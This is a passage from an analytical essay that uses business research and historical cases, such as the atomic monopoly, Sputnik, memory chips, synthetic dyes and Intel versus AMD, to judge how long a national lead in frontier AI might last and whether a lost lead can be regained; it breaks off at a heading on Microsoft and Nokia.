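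One problem was survivor bias. The databases covered only companies that were still in the market, so a pioneer that had failed didn't lower the average. Another problem was that the companies classified themselves. In PIMS, 52 percent said they were pioneers, including companies that competed directly with each other. A successful company may come to believe it was first after the real pioneer has disappeared.

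Golder and Tellis used sources written while each market was forming. From 450 articles and 125 books, they identified the first company to enter each of 50 product categories, and they collected full figures for 36. Some of the early companies they found have since been forgotten. In 1967, for example, a magazine called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, a pioneer in restaurant franchising.

They then compared pioneers with early leaders, the companies that had the largest share when a market was starting to grow. By about 1990, the two groups had fared very differently:

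| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Excluding the pioneers that failed raises the average market share of pioneers from 10 to 19 percent, so survivor bias explains about half of the gap between 10 percent and the older figure of 30 percent. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years.

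Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in the postwar categories. That is encouraging for followers, but more than half of the early leaders still led decades later. Today's frontier AI companies are probably more like early leaders than pioneers, since they already sell to a large and growing market. But an early leader has by definition already beaten its rivals, so some of its later success must come from the skill and money that put it ahead.

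Golder and Tellis deliberately included markets with famous pioneers and long-lasting leaders, so a random sample might have made pioneers look even worse. A more serious difficulty is deciding where one market ends and another begins. They count Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines because 3M was selling one nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier. Golder and Tellis reply that defining categories narrowly enough would make every leader a pioneer.

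Pioneers did worse where technology changed quickly. In durable goods, 67 percent of them failed, compared with 28 percent in nondurable goods, a difference Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change in durable goods. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 categories, reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited from better technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared a lot about quality. Both conditions seem to hold in AI, so the record of pioneers in durable goods is probably the better guide.

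Even pioneers that survive tend to lose their advantage eventually. Lieberman and Montgomery cite an analysis of the PIMS data in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. In *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, which covers surviving brands in 34 categories of consumer goods, the second company to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's advantage in market share.

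### The cost and speed of copying

In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Schwartz and Wagner published the first measurements of what it costs to copy a new product legally. They collected data on 48 products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. The cost of imitation included everything from research to building a plant and starting to sell.

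On average, imitators spent 65 percent as much money and 70 percent as much time as the innovator, according to Mansfield's account in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the products, so the figures for those are the innovating company's estimates.

Imitation costs varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, the imitator saved nothing, often because the innovator had know-how from making related products that its patents didn't reveal. The patents did much less to stop imitators. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent, and rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

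Copying usually cost less than inventing, but it was still costly. How far an imitator lags also depends on when it starts. In a 1985 survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information about the new product or process itself within about a year.

Suppose an innovator needs five years to bring a product to market, and an imitator needs 70 percent of that, or three and a half years. An imitator that starts when the product launches ends up three and a half years behind. One that hears about the project after 18 months and starts at once launches at the same time as the innovator. Most real cases probably fall in between, because part of the imitator's saving comes from studying the finished product.

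A company can also know about a rival's work before it can build on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long new ideas take to spread. Between firms, the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than those Mansfield found, presumably because a company has to produce some work of its own before it can cite a rival.

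Competitors now arrive much sooner than they used to. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major innovations and measured the time between each product's launch and the entry of its first competitors. This time fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the 20th century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They found that it fell mainly because knowledge and skills moved more easily between firms.

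The data cover only 46 products over a century, so the average for any one period is rough, but a fall of nearly 90 percent is hard to explain by chance. A competitor entering the market may start with a much worse product than the leader's, so 3.4 years is closer to a minimum for how long these leads lasted than to an average.

### How long countries took to adopt technologies

Technologies have spread between countries much more slowly than between companies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

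A country can get its first computers soon after their invention and still have very few per person decades later. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, therefore estimated the date of adoption separately from the intensity of use, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average delay in adoption was 42 years. Once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri concluded that differences in how fast and how widely technologies spread explain most of the growing gap in productivity between countries, and that intensity of use matters more than the date of arrival.

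*How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer information and energy technologies, bringing the total to 31. The results hardly changed. The delay was 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies did.

These averages are more relevant to the lead in using AI across an economy than to the lead in building it. They measure the use of a technology rather than the ability to make it, and they include many poor countries, so they don't imply that China would need 40 years to match an American AI model. A country could match the best models within months and still take decades to use them as widely as the leader does.

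In *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006), Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured a lag very similar to the lag in AI. For ten technologies and 185 countries, they calculated how many years earlier the United States had reached each country's current intensity of use. The lags were large and often about as long as the countries' lags in income per person.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also from 2006, the same three economists found that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 percent a year. At that rate, a gap halves in about 17 years. Gaps shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

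However, they also found that countries ranked in much the same order for one technology after another, even though followers were catching up in each. This is decent evidence that national leads can last even when no single technology stays exclusive for long. The pattern mostly reflects the difference between rich and poor countries, though, so it is weak evidence about two countries that are both near the frontier.

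### How often a former leader returns

Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013) found in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* that brands rarely regain a lost lead. They identified the leading brands in 125 consumer categories at seven dates between 1921 and 2010. It took 12 to 52 years for half of the leaders to lose their position, depending on the era and the type of product. Leads ended considerably sooner in recent eras.

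strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership* explains how they counted returns. They compared the leader at each date with the leader at the next one. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* gives the totals. In 330 of 500 cases the leader was the same, and in 18 cases a former leader had come back.

An old leader returned in 18 of the 170 cases in which leadership changed hands, or about 11 percent. The Tuck article gives this figure as 4 percent, but that is the share of all 500 cases, including those in which the leader never changed.

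Even 11 percent is probably too low, because the first comparison for each category had no earlier leader on record that could return. The first two dates are also 41 years apart, so a brand that lost the lead in 1930 and regained it in 1950 would count as never having lost it.

Golder, Irwin and Mitra also looked at 883 categories quarter by quarter from 2003 to 2008. Here returns were common, but most of them came quickly:

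| Quarters after losing the lead | Returns | Returns per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1,004 | 335 |
| 4 to 16 | 219 | 17 |
| 17 to 18 | 4 | 2 |

These counts don't establish that a former leader has only nine months to recover. Many of the quick returns may involve pairs of brands of nearly equal size that kept trading the lead. The data also cover only 23 quarters, so a return after 17 quarters could appear only if the brand had lost the lead in the first six. The counts also leave out brands that never regained the lead, so they don't give the probability of a return.

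There are three more reasons why 11 percent is a poor estimate of the chance that the United States would regain a lost lead in AI.

First, a consumer brand usually has many rivals. If ten challengers were equally likely to take first place next, a former leader among them would do so only 10 percent of the time, even if losing the lead had not weakened it. But if only two countries can compete at the frontier and one passes the other, the next change of leader must put the former leader back in first place.

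Second, brands often lose the lead because they are getting worse. Golder told Tuck that losing it is "a sign that something's going wrong." An AI developer that fell behind because the law made it slow down might be as capable as ever. But Golder also thinks retailers, employees and the company's own managers shift their support to brands that are growing. An AI developer's investors and engineers might do the same.

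Third, market share is different from technical rank. The marketing scholar Ashish Sood describes a case in lighting where gas discharge fell behind a competing technology, arc discharge. After stagnating for many years, gas discharge improved a lot and became superior again, almost 20 years after losing the lead. This single example involves a technology rather than a company, but it shows that technical rank can reverse after a long time.

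The statistics may also understate how long leads would last in AI, because most of these products, such as disposable diapers, didn't help their makers develop the next version. The nearest parallel in this literature is Samsung's lead in memory chips, which Lieberman and Montgomery say the company sustained by reinvesting the high profits from the start of each generation in the next one. AI companies can do the same, and they can also use their models to help develop the next generation.

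## Countries that kept, lost or regained a lead

Some countries have lost a technological lead for good, and others have regained one within a decade. A few chosen cases can show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common each is. Unlike market-share statistics, case histories can also show whether a leader did anything decisive with its lead while it lasted.

### The American atomic monopoly

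The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest case to what people fear about AI. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, and for four years it was the only country with the most powerful weapon yet made. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949.

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last longer. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, gives the CIA's estimates of when the first Soviet bomb would be ready:

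| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Same as in July 1948 |

The last of these estimates came five days before the Soviet test. Weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced it, CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

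The analysts based their reasoning mainly on the supply of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for producing uranium, and the analysts assumed these controls were working. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining usable ore in the Urals.

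The CIA had evidence that should have changed its mind. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was producing 30 tons of purified calcium a month for shipment to the Soviet Union, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. The analysts worked out that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because they had estimated that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore.

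The worst-case calculation made in June 1947 gave a date for the first Soviet bomb that was only about four months too late. It was based on the assumption that the Soviet program had just reached the stage the American one had reached in December 1942, with a small experimental reactor. At the American pace, a bomb would follow by January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up in December 1946, four years after the American one. The bomb took another 32 months, about as long as it had taken the Americans, so the lag stayed at about four years.

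The Lyncean Group notes that, thanks to espionage, the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The CIA believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project. Steury writes that the Soviets could also draw on captured German scientists and an official American account of the project published in 1945, and that they knew a bomb could be made to work.

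Espionage could give the Soviet Union a bomb design, but not uranium or reactors. So it probably saved some time without being the main reason the country caught up. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested its own design, which was lighter and more powerful than its first bomb.

Estimates of China's progress in AI could go wrong in the same way if they rely too much on its shortage of chips, although advanced chips, unlike minerals, have to be manufactured.

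The hydrogen bomb shows how much the length of a lag can depend on what counts as catching up. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who say the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. But the Soviet device had only about one twenty-fifth of the explosive power and used a more limited design. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of the more powerful two-stage type in November 1955, three years after the United States. The American device of 1952, though, was far too big to use as a weapon.

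### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

For much of its atomic monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 the country had fewer than a dozen uranium and plutonium bomb cores, while the armed forces thought a war would take about 400 bombs. For a time, technical problems threatened to close part of the plant that produced the plutonium.

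More bombs might not have been enough either. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The report concluded that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. Other studies found that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe.

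The government was also unwilling to start a war. Several generals and admirals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack, and in 1947 a board reviewing atomic tests recommended that the United States prepare to strike first. The Joint Chiefs marked the recommendation for Truman's attention. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When General Orvil Anderson publicly called for preventive war in 1950, the Air Force removed him from his post.

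According to CrimeReads, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall had to point out that the US government had no policy on when to start an atomic war, and that it wasn't clear who could give the order.

While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The monopoly may have deterred something worse, such as an invasion of Western Europe, but it didn't let the United States dictate terms. It was far more useful in 1945 against Japan, which was already losing the war and could not retaliate.

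A lead in AI might be easier to use, because a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for factories to build weapons. A government might still hesitate, as Truman did, but it may be most tempted to use its lead when it is about to lose it. Much of the pressure for preventive war against the Soviet Union came from officers who expected it to have atomic bombs soon.

### The United States after Sputnik

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in technology generally. In spaceflight, it stayed behind on most of the famous firsts for about eight years:

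| Achievement | Soviet Union | United States | American lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | October 1957 | January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | April 1961 | February 1962 | 10 months |
| Spacewalk | March 1965 | June 1965 | Under 3 months |
| Soft landing on the Moon | February 1966 | June 1966 | 4 months |
| Docking in orbit | October 1967 | March 1966 | 19 months ahead |
| People on the Moon | Never | July 1969 | Not applicable |

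The Soviet lead came largely from one big rocket designed to carry a heavy nuclear warhead. The United States was not as far behind as it looked. An American army rocket could probably have put a small satellite into orbit in 1956, but the government had given the job to a different program.

The United States then took the lead by spending heavily. It founded NASA in 1958, and by 1966 the agency was receiving more than 4 percent of the federal budget. Choosing the Moon as the target also helped. In 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised that landing people there would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the ones the Soviets had. Both countries would have to build a new rocket, so the Soviet head start would matter much less. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights.

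The United States, which had a much larger economy, recovered by leapfrogging and copied little. Its recovery resembles the old leader's return in Gan's model, where superior compute makes up for lost time.

The United States had never led in spaceflight before 1957, though, so the space race is better evidence that a follower can overtake a leader than that a former leader can regain its lead. The American lags were also short, and the Soviet Union could not use its lead to stop American research. The military advantage that Sputnik seemed to reveal was mostly imaginary, and by 1961 the United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union.

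### Memory chips and the return of the American industry

Semiconductors are a clearer case of a country regaining a lost lead. American companies invented DRAM, the main kind of computer memory chip, and in the mid-1970s they sold nearly all of the world's supply. By 1986 Japanese companies had about three quarters of the market. They had licensed American technology, but they passed the Americans mostly by making chips with fewer defects and continuing to invest when demand was weak.

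The loss soon spread to the whole industry. In 1988 Japanese companies had about 50 percent of world semiconductor sales and American companies about 37 percent. But the Americans were back in first place by 1993. By 2019 they had about half of the market and the Japanese about a tenth.

American companies did not regain their lead in memory chips. Most of them, including Intel, stopped making memory chips in the 1980s and concentrated on microprocessors and other chips in which design mattered more. South Korean companies took the lead in memory instead, and Samsung became the largest producer in the early 1990s.

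People still disagree about how much the government contributed. In 1987, 14 American companies set up Sematech, a research consortium to improve chip manufacturing, and the government paid about half of its roughly $200 million annual budget. Its supporters credit it with saving American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that Sematech's members cut their own research spending by about 9 percent. This suggests that they stopped duplicating each other's work, which is useful but provides little evidence that the consortium rescued the industry.

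The other policy was a trade agreement in 1986. Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips abroad below cost, and the United States expected foreign companies to reach 20 percent of the Japanese chip market. Their share rose from about 10 percent to 20 percent by the end of 1992, so the agreement probably helped American exporters. But it also raised the price of memory chips, which hurt American computer makers, increased Japanese chip companies' profits, and made it easier for Korean companies to enter the market.

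The growth of personal computers, which ran mostly on American microprocessors, would have helped American companies even without either policy. Japan's economy also slumped after 1990. Because these causes overlapped within a few years, we can't separate their effects from this case alone.

Japan's lead in chips did not let it shut American companies out, and it probably never wanted to. Japan depended on the United States for its defense and sold its chips to anyone who would buy them. China might be less cooperative with an American developer trying to catch up with it in AI.

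### How Britain lost synthetic dyes

In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student in London, made a purple dye by accident while trying to synthesize quinine. Britain had nearly everything it needed to build an industry on the discovery, including plenty of coal tar, the raw material, and the world's largest textile industry to buy the dyes. But German companies overtook the British in the 1870s. By 1913 they made about 85 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, and Britain imported most of the dyes it used.

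German companies began by copying British and French dyes, which was easier because Germany had no national patent law until 1877. They also benefited when German chemists who had worked in Britain returned home. Perkin's teacher, August Wilhelm Hofmann, who had been running a chemistry college in London, moved back in 1865, and several others did so around that time.

The Germans got so far ahead through research, not copying. Their universities trained many more chemists than Britain's, and companies such as Bayer and BASF hired them in large numbers to look for new dyes systematically. British textile makers could buy good German dyes cheaply, so they had little reason to complain.

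The First World War cut off Britain's supply of German dyes. The British government then paid to expand the domestic industry, took over German patents, and in 1920 banned most dye imports without a license. By the 1930s, British factories supplied most of the home market. So a country that was decades behind could rebuild its capability in 10 or 15 years once it was willing to pay for it. But Britain never regained the world lead. Its best later achievement came in 1956, when the British company ICI launched the first dyes that bond chemically with cotton.

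German dye plants were also useful for making explosives and poison gas, so the lead had military value. It didn't win Germany the war.

### Why Soviet computing never caught up

Soviet engineers built good computers of their own in the 1950s and 1960s. But the country produced many models that could not run one another's programs, and there was never enough software. IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, announced in 1964, a family of computers that all ran the same programs. In the late 1960s, the Soviet government decided to copy the System/360.

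The first Soviet copies of the IBM System/360 appeared around 1972, after IBM had announced the machine's successor, the System/370, in 1970. Soviet engineers copied that too, again years after the original. The Soviet Union was still behind in computing when it dissolved in 1991.

Many Soviet computer scientists opposed the decision to copy IBM computers, and some later blamed it for the country's backwardness. Copying took engineers away from original designs, but it gave the country access to a huge library of IBM programs. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives, and Western export controls kept them from buying the best equipment, so original designs might well have fallen just as far behind.

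Chinese AI laboratories copy, as Soviet computer makers did, but they also publish their own methods and compete with one another for customers. The Soviet case is therefore more useful as a warning about copying without a strong industry than as a forecast for China.

### Has copying become harder?

A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make the quiet propellers used on American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, use this example and a comparison of two countries trying to catch up a century apart to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate.

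In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and well armed that it made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early reports about the new design. Even so, German battleships matched the British ones within three to five years and surpassed them in some respects. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their targets.

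The United States put the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005. China had far more help in copying it than Germany had with the *Dreadnought*. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for stealth fighters, and China also obtained the wreck of an older American stealth aircraft. Between 2010 and 2015, it spent about $22 billion developing an engine. But when China's J-20 entered service in 2017, it was easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker engines.

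Gilli and Gilli give two reasons for the difference:

1. **A follower needs a much stronger industry before it can copy anything.** A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. In 1914 a car factory could switch to aircraft engines, but the skills and machines for a modern fighter have few civilian uses.
2. **Much of the knowledge is not in the blueprints.** Thousands of engineers each know small details that they learned by trial and error. A spy or a defector can pass on only a fraction of this.

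Even the country that invented something can lose the knowledge needed to make it. When the United States tried to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process and nearly all of the experts had left. Reproducing the material took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion. These examples support the earlier point about lockout, that a leader that slows down should keep its teams together.

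The comparison with China is less conclusive. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years from the start of the project to entry into service. Copying therefore saved China little time, but China took no longer than the United States despite starting with much less experience. The J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22. China has since fitted the J-20 with better domestic engines and built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. Two cases are also little evidence for a theory about a century of weapons.

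The argument applies only partly to AI. Someone who steals the blueprints of a fighter jet still has to manufacture it, but a trained model is a file that a thief with enough chips can run immediately. Training the next model is more like building the jet, since it takes expensive equipment and an experienced team. Stealing a model could therefore close the capability gap at once without enabling the thief to keep up as newer models are trained.

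### Owning a technology and using it well

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains Germany's success with battleships differently. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, his 2010 book argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much the armed forces have to reorganize to use it. The *Dreadnought* helped Germany because Britain's huge fleet of older ships suddenly lost much of its value, and Germany had less to replace.

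Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little reorganization of the armed forces, and even a crude bomb is powerful. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a lot of reorganization. Most navies never tried to match the American carriers and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against them. A country that is behind may be able to make the leader's advantage less useful without catching up.

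Britain invented the aircraft carrier but lost its lead by using it badly. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, writes that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so good at fighting with battleships that it used the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. Japan and the United States used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare.

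Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI. If it depended on secret military research or on computing power that few could afford, he expected the first countries to develop it to keep their advantage for longer. Frontier AI has since proved both commercial and extremely expensive, so his theory gives reasons to expect both a quick spread and a longer-lasting lead.

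Gilli and Gilli ask whether a follower can build the equipment, while Horowitz asks whether its armed forces can pay for it and change enough to use it, so they disagree less than it may seem. A follower in AI could get the technology by downloading an open-weight model, but its armed forces could still lack the money or fail to make the changes needed to use it.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, thinks the race to invent first gets too much attention. In a review of his book, the IMF (2024) says he rejects the popular theory that a country rises to the top by dominating the newest industries. According to a summary from his university, the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he instead looks at why some countries were better at adopting new technologies at scale.

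Dyes and memory chips both fit Ding's view. Germany dominated dyes before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy, which he attributes to how widely it spread machine-based manufacturing and the engineering skills that went with it. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the American economy, where computer use spread more widely.

If Ding is right, falling some months behind at the AI frontier would do little economic harm to a country that kept putting good models to use. But he explains changes in economic power over decades, so his cases are little help in judging whether a country could use a better model to do lasting damage in six months. The atomic monopoly is a better guide to that question, though it is only one case.

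The former leaders in these histories that came back did so by succeeding at something new, rather than by winning the same contest again. American chip companies returned through microprocessors, and Britain later succeeded with a new kind of dye. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but launched the first space station in 1971. A former leader in AI might likewise have a better chance with a new method than by repeating what its rival did.

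| Lead | How long it lasted | What the follower copied | Did the first leader return? | Was the lead decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly | 4 years | Probably the bomb design | No, the monopoly was gone for good | Not against the Soviet Union |
| Soviet lead in spaceflight | About 8 years | Very little | Only in some areas, such as space stations | No |
| American lead in semiconductors | Until the mid-1980s | Licensed technology | Yes, by 1993, but not in memory | No |
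| British lead in synthetic dyes | Under 20 years | Dyes, and the skills of returning chemists | No, though it rebuilt its industry | No |
| American lead in computers over the Soviet Union | Until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 | Whole IBM designs | It never lost the lead | Unclear, since the Soviet economy had many other problems |

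## Companies that lost a lead, and which of them recovered

A former leader often still has money, customers, skilled staff and factories, which give it an advantage over a newcomer. A common explanation of corporate comebacks is that a company recovers if it keeps these resources until a change in technology gives it an opening. Some companies had both the resources and the opening and still failed, so the explanation needs testing against failures as well as successes.

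### Intel's recovery against AMD

Intel and AMD both make x86 processors, the main chips in most personal computers and servers. In April 2003 AMD launched Opteron, a server chip that extended x86 from 32 to 64 bits, which let computers use far more memory and still run their old programs. Intel kept its x86 server chips at 32 bits because it wanted customers to move to Itanium, a separate 64-bit design, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Finally Breaks The 10 Percent Server Share Barrier*.

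AMD's share of x86 server chips peaked at 26.2 percent in the second quarter of 2006. BetaNews' *AMD Server Share Jumps in 2Q* (2006) reports that Intel's share of all x86 processors fell from 82.2 to 72.6 percent in a year. AMD had also led in performance per watt for much of the previous two years, according to Network Computing's *AMD's Opteron Gains Ground Against Intel* (2006).

Intel needed about three years to catch up with AMD technically. In 2004 it adopted AMD's 64-bit extensions under a patent agreement between the companies. In mid-2006 it replaced its power-hungry desktop design with the Core line, which grew out of a laptop chip its engineers in Israel had already developed.

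It could also afford the change. Intel's *Form 10-K* for 2006, its annual report to regulators, and its earlier accounts show what it had to work with:

| | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $38.8 billion | $35.4 billion |
| Operating profit | $12.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Research and development | $5.1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Employees | 99,900 | 94,100 |

Intel didn't cut research when its profits halved, although more than half of the increase in its research spending came from share-based pay. Its factories were also about a year ahead of AMD's.

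Intel may also have gained time in less respectable ways. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Intel Corporation* (2009), alleges that Intel punished computer makers for buying AMD chips, and so slowed AMD's sales until Intel could catch up. It adds that the largest computer makers couldn't credibly threaten to leave Intel, because only Intel could supply nearly all the processors they needed. Intel replied that AMD's troubles had more to do with AMD's own execution, according to eWeek. *FTC Sues Intel over Anticompetitive Behavior* (Burt, 2009) reports that Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle their dispute. Intel also settled with the FTC before trial. Both explanations are plausible, since AMD's next big server chip, in 2007, was late and had a serious bug.

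Market share lagged behind technology. Months after Intel released Core, AMD reached a record 25.3 percent of the whole x86 market, although Intel was already regaining share in servers, according to CRN's *AMD Chips Away At Intel Market Share*. By late 2017, AMD had less than 1 percent of the server market.

### AMD's return with fewer resources

AMD then made its own comeback. In 2016 it spent about $1 billion on research and development, while Intel spent almost $13 billion. AMD had given up its factories in 2009 because it could no longer afford them. Even so, its EPYC server chips, launched in 2017, overtook Intel's on many measures within a few years. In the third quarter of 2026 AMD had 35.5 percent of the server market, according to *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026).

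Having no factories turned out to be an advantage for AMD, because it could hire TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for others, just as TSMC was overtaking Intel. The Next Platform argues that AMD would have had manufacturing trouble too if it had kept its factories, whose new owner gave up on the next generation of chips in 2018.

### Intel's lost lead in manufacturing

In 2012 Intel was about three years ahead of TSMC in adopting a new three-dimensional type of transistor. Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Intel's 10-nanometer process was due around 2016 but didn't reach high volume until 2019, and TSMC was already making 7-nanometer chips in 2018 (Fortune 2020). Intel's 10-nanometer chips were about as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometer ones, so the gap was smaller than the names imply, but TSMC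 reached that density first.

Intel's next process was also late. In July 2020 the company said it was 12 months behind schedule and might have to use a competitor's factories (Pressman, 2020, *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*).

Intel fell behind because it tried to introduce too many difficult changes at once and was slow to adopt machines that print finer patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. It did not lack money. Intel spent $13.6 billion on research and development in 2020, compared with TSMC's $3.7 billion, although Intel's figure includes designing chips as well as making them. TSMC also had the smartphone business, and huge orders from Apple and other customers paid for new factories and gave its engineers more practice. Intel had turned down the chance to make the first iPhone's processor.

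By late 2026 Intel had recovered only partly. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November that it had signed the first outside customer for its 18A chip process, and that the yield, or share of usable chips, had reached 70 percent. But he did not name the customer or say which measure of yield he meant (Rojas 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer will use an improved version of 18A that entered trial production in June.

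Intel is still a tiny competitor to TSMC in making chips for other companies. Its manufacturing business brought in $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026, up from $22 million a year earlier (marklapedus, *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*). TSMC's sales averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. Intel's manufacturing business had lost $28 billion since the start of 2024 before losing another $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

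Intel can bear such losses partly because the AI boom has raised demand for its processors. Its data center revenue rose 78 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The US government also helped by taking a stake of about 10 percent in 2025. But even with record demand, Intel's share of x86 chips for PCs and servers fell to 69.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1995, according to Martin's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026). Its share rose slightly the next quarter.

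Eight years after TSMC passed it, Intel's technology is competitive again, but the company has not regained the lead. Intel has also made its recovery harder. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, reports that the company cancelled factories in three countries and then ran short of capacity.

### Swiss watches after quartz

Swiss engineers built some of the first prototypes of the quartz wristwatch, which keeps time by the vibrations of a small crystal. But the Japanese company Seiko was the first to sell one, in December 1969. Quartz watches were far more accurate than mechanical ones and soon became much cheaper. Employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to a little over 30,000 in the mid-1980s.

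The Swiss watch industry began its recovery with a quartz watch. In 1983 Swiss banks arranged a merger of the country's two largest watch groups, which were close to collapse. The same year, one of the groups launched the Swatch, a plastic quartz watch with 51 parts that machines could assemble cheaply. It sold in the millions, but Switzerland never regained its lead in the number of watches sold.

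Swiss companies turned the mechanical watch into a luxury that buyers paid more for because it was old-fashioned and hard to make. Switzerland now makes roughly 2 percent of the world's watches but earns about half of the industry's revenue, and mechanical watches bring in most of its watch export income.

The companies needed old skills and machines that had looked worthless a few years earlier. In 1975 the American owners of Zenith, a Swiss watchmaker, ordered it to stop making mechanical watches and get rid of the equipment. A workshop manager, Charles Vermot, hid the tools and plans for its best movement in an attic. Zenith used them to restart production in the 1980s, and Rolex bought movements from Zenith for one of its own best-known models.

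This kind of recovery is hard to imagine at the AI frontier, because a government worried about cyberattacks won't prefer an outdated model the way some people will pay extra for a watch that keeps worse time. A country that had lost its lead at the frontier could still earn a lot from specialized AI products, but that would do little for its security.

### Microsoft and Nokia

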